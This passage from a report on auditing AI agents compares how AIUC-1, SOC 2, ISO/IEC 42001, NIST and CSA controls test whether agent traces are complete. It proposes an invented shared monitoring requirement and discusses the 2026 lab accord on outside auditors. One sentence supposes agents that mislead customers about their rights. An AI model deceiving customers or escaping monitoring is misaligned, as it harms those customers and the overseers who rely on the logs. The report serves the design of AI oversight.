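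Assessors can accept screenshots for the core parts, so a certificate is weak evidence that the logs are complete. A buyer should ask what the assessor examined and, because AIUC revises the standard, which version the supplier passed.

The certificate is nevertheless gaining recognition. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* that companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security assessments have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries since July 2026. In November, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it was fully accredited to assess companies against the standard.

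### Several audits of the same refunds

A builder that sells refund agents could soon need a SOC 2 audit for one customer, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit for another and an AIUC-1 audit for a third. Each auditor would request the traces, interview the same engineers and write a separate report.

Some of this duplication is already shrinking. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents in October 2026. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A joint audit can reduce interviews and paperwork, but it doesn't make either test stricter. If the SOC 2 part contains no control on agents and the AIUC-1 part allows a screenshot as evidence, the combined report still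 won't reveal the 60 missing refunds.

A crosswalk, a table that matches the controls of one framework with those of another, can also reduce the work. The newsletter Resilient Cyber praises AIUC-1 because its crosswalks map every requirement to existing standards, and argues that rules for agents should extend what organisations already have. That is reasonable, since few companies would welcome a separate system, but a crosswalk shows only that two controls concern the same subject.

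Take the retailer's test of completeness, which requires 99.9% of the refunds in the ledger to appear in the traces. The result would be useful evidence under every framework here, but the reverse rarely holds:

| Framework | Nearest control | Would a pass show 99.9% completeness? |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | AU-12 and CA-7 | Only if the retailer entered that figure in CA-7 |
| Cybersecurity Framework | PR.PS-04, on generating log records | No |
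| AI Controls Matrix | LOG-09 | No, because the guideline has no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.6.2.8 | Only if the retailer's own procedure sets the figure |
| AIUC-1 | E015 | No, because a screenshot of the settings can be enough |

Evidence from a strict test can support a looser control, but passing the looser control can't replace the strict test. A company can avoid repeated work by running the strictest version once and giving the result to every auditor. Many companies will be tempted instead to pass the easiest framework first and use a crosswalk to claim the others.

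Some duplication is useful because a second auditor may plant violations that the first never thought of, such as customers who falsely claim a late delivery. Auditors should therefore choose their planted violations separately. They could share the inventory, the ledger and the matching results, since anyone who repeated that work would get the same numbers.

### One shared set of requirements

A shared set would go further than a crosswalk, because every framework would cite the same text. One entry might read like this (the identifier and numbers are invented):

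> **MON-2, version 1.0: Completeness.** At least once every *[period, up to one month]*, the organisation must compare its traces with a record of *[actions]* that neither the agent nor its operators write. At least *[share, no lower than 99%]* of the actions in that record must appear in the traces. The organisation must report both counts and explain each difference.

Each framework could take this in without changing its own structure:

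| Framework | Where MON-2 would go |
|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | An agent overlay enters it as a metric in CA-7 |
| The key practices | The agencies add its identifier beside the Cybersecurity Framework codes |
| AI Controls Matrix | The guideline for LOG-09 gains it as a step |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation adopts it in its procedure for A.6.2.8 |
| AIUC-1 | The result replaces the screenshot as core evidence |

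Every certificate would have to state which edition of the requirements the auditor used, because the result can depend on it. If the next edition raised the lowest permitted share from 99% to 99.5%, a retailer with 99.2% would pass under the old edition and fail under the new one. The maintainers could change the first digit of the version number whenever a pass might become a fail, and the second digit for clarifications. They should also keep old editions available, since an auditor who examines last year's records needs the edition that applied then.

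A framework would cite one edition and give companies a date by which to move to the next. This would take some work every few years, but far less than rewriting five separate controls. NIST plans to release its overlays in several data formats, so software could compare a company's entries with the minimum.

There are good arguments against a shared set. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC argues that requirements for reviewing AI need not prescribe one certification framework or a standard package of evidence. AIUC considers it enough for the conclusion to be transparent, based on evidence, proportionate to the risk and kept up to date. This leaves room for better methods, which matters because nobody has much evidence on which thresholds work.

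MON-2 defines completeness and how to count it, but lets the company choose the actions, the outside record and the software. Without a common definition, one builder could report 99.9% completeness for model calls and another 99.9% for payments, and a customer might think the results were equivalent.

Shared mistakes are a more serious concern. If the set omitted agents that mislead customers about their rights, every framework that relied on it would have the same gap, and holding several certificates would only add to the false comfort. Each framework's owner should therefore be free to add requirements and publish them, so that the others can adopt the useful ones.

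It is also unclear who should maintain the set. NIST publishes its documents for free, but its overlay project is behind schedule. ISO has an established process for revising standards, but it charges for the text. The Cloud Security Alliance and AIUC can move faster, though each benefits when more companies use its framework. A small joint group with a public record of changes might work, provided no single member could block a stricter test.

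### Auditors before standards

Six large AI companies will soon face a version of this problem. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that the labs have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to establish minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The article also gives a January date for board reviews.

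The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have common standards for those auditors to apply. One advantage is that experienced auditors could point out which draft standards nobody could test. But the companies will sign contracts before they know how much work the audits require, and a fixed fee could limit how thoroughly an auditor checks.

The January standards could include a few of the measures described here, such as the share of agents' activity that monitoring covers and the share of planted violations that reach a human reviewer. If the standards require only that each company monitor its agents, each auditor will have to decide what counts as monitoring, and readers will have no sound way to compare the six reports.
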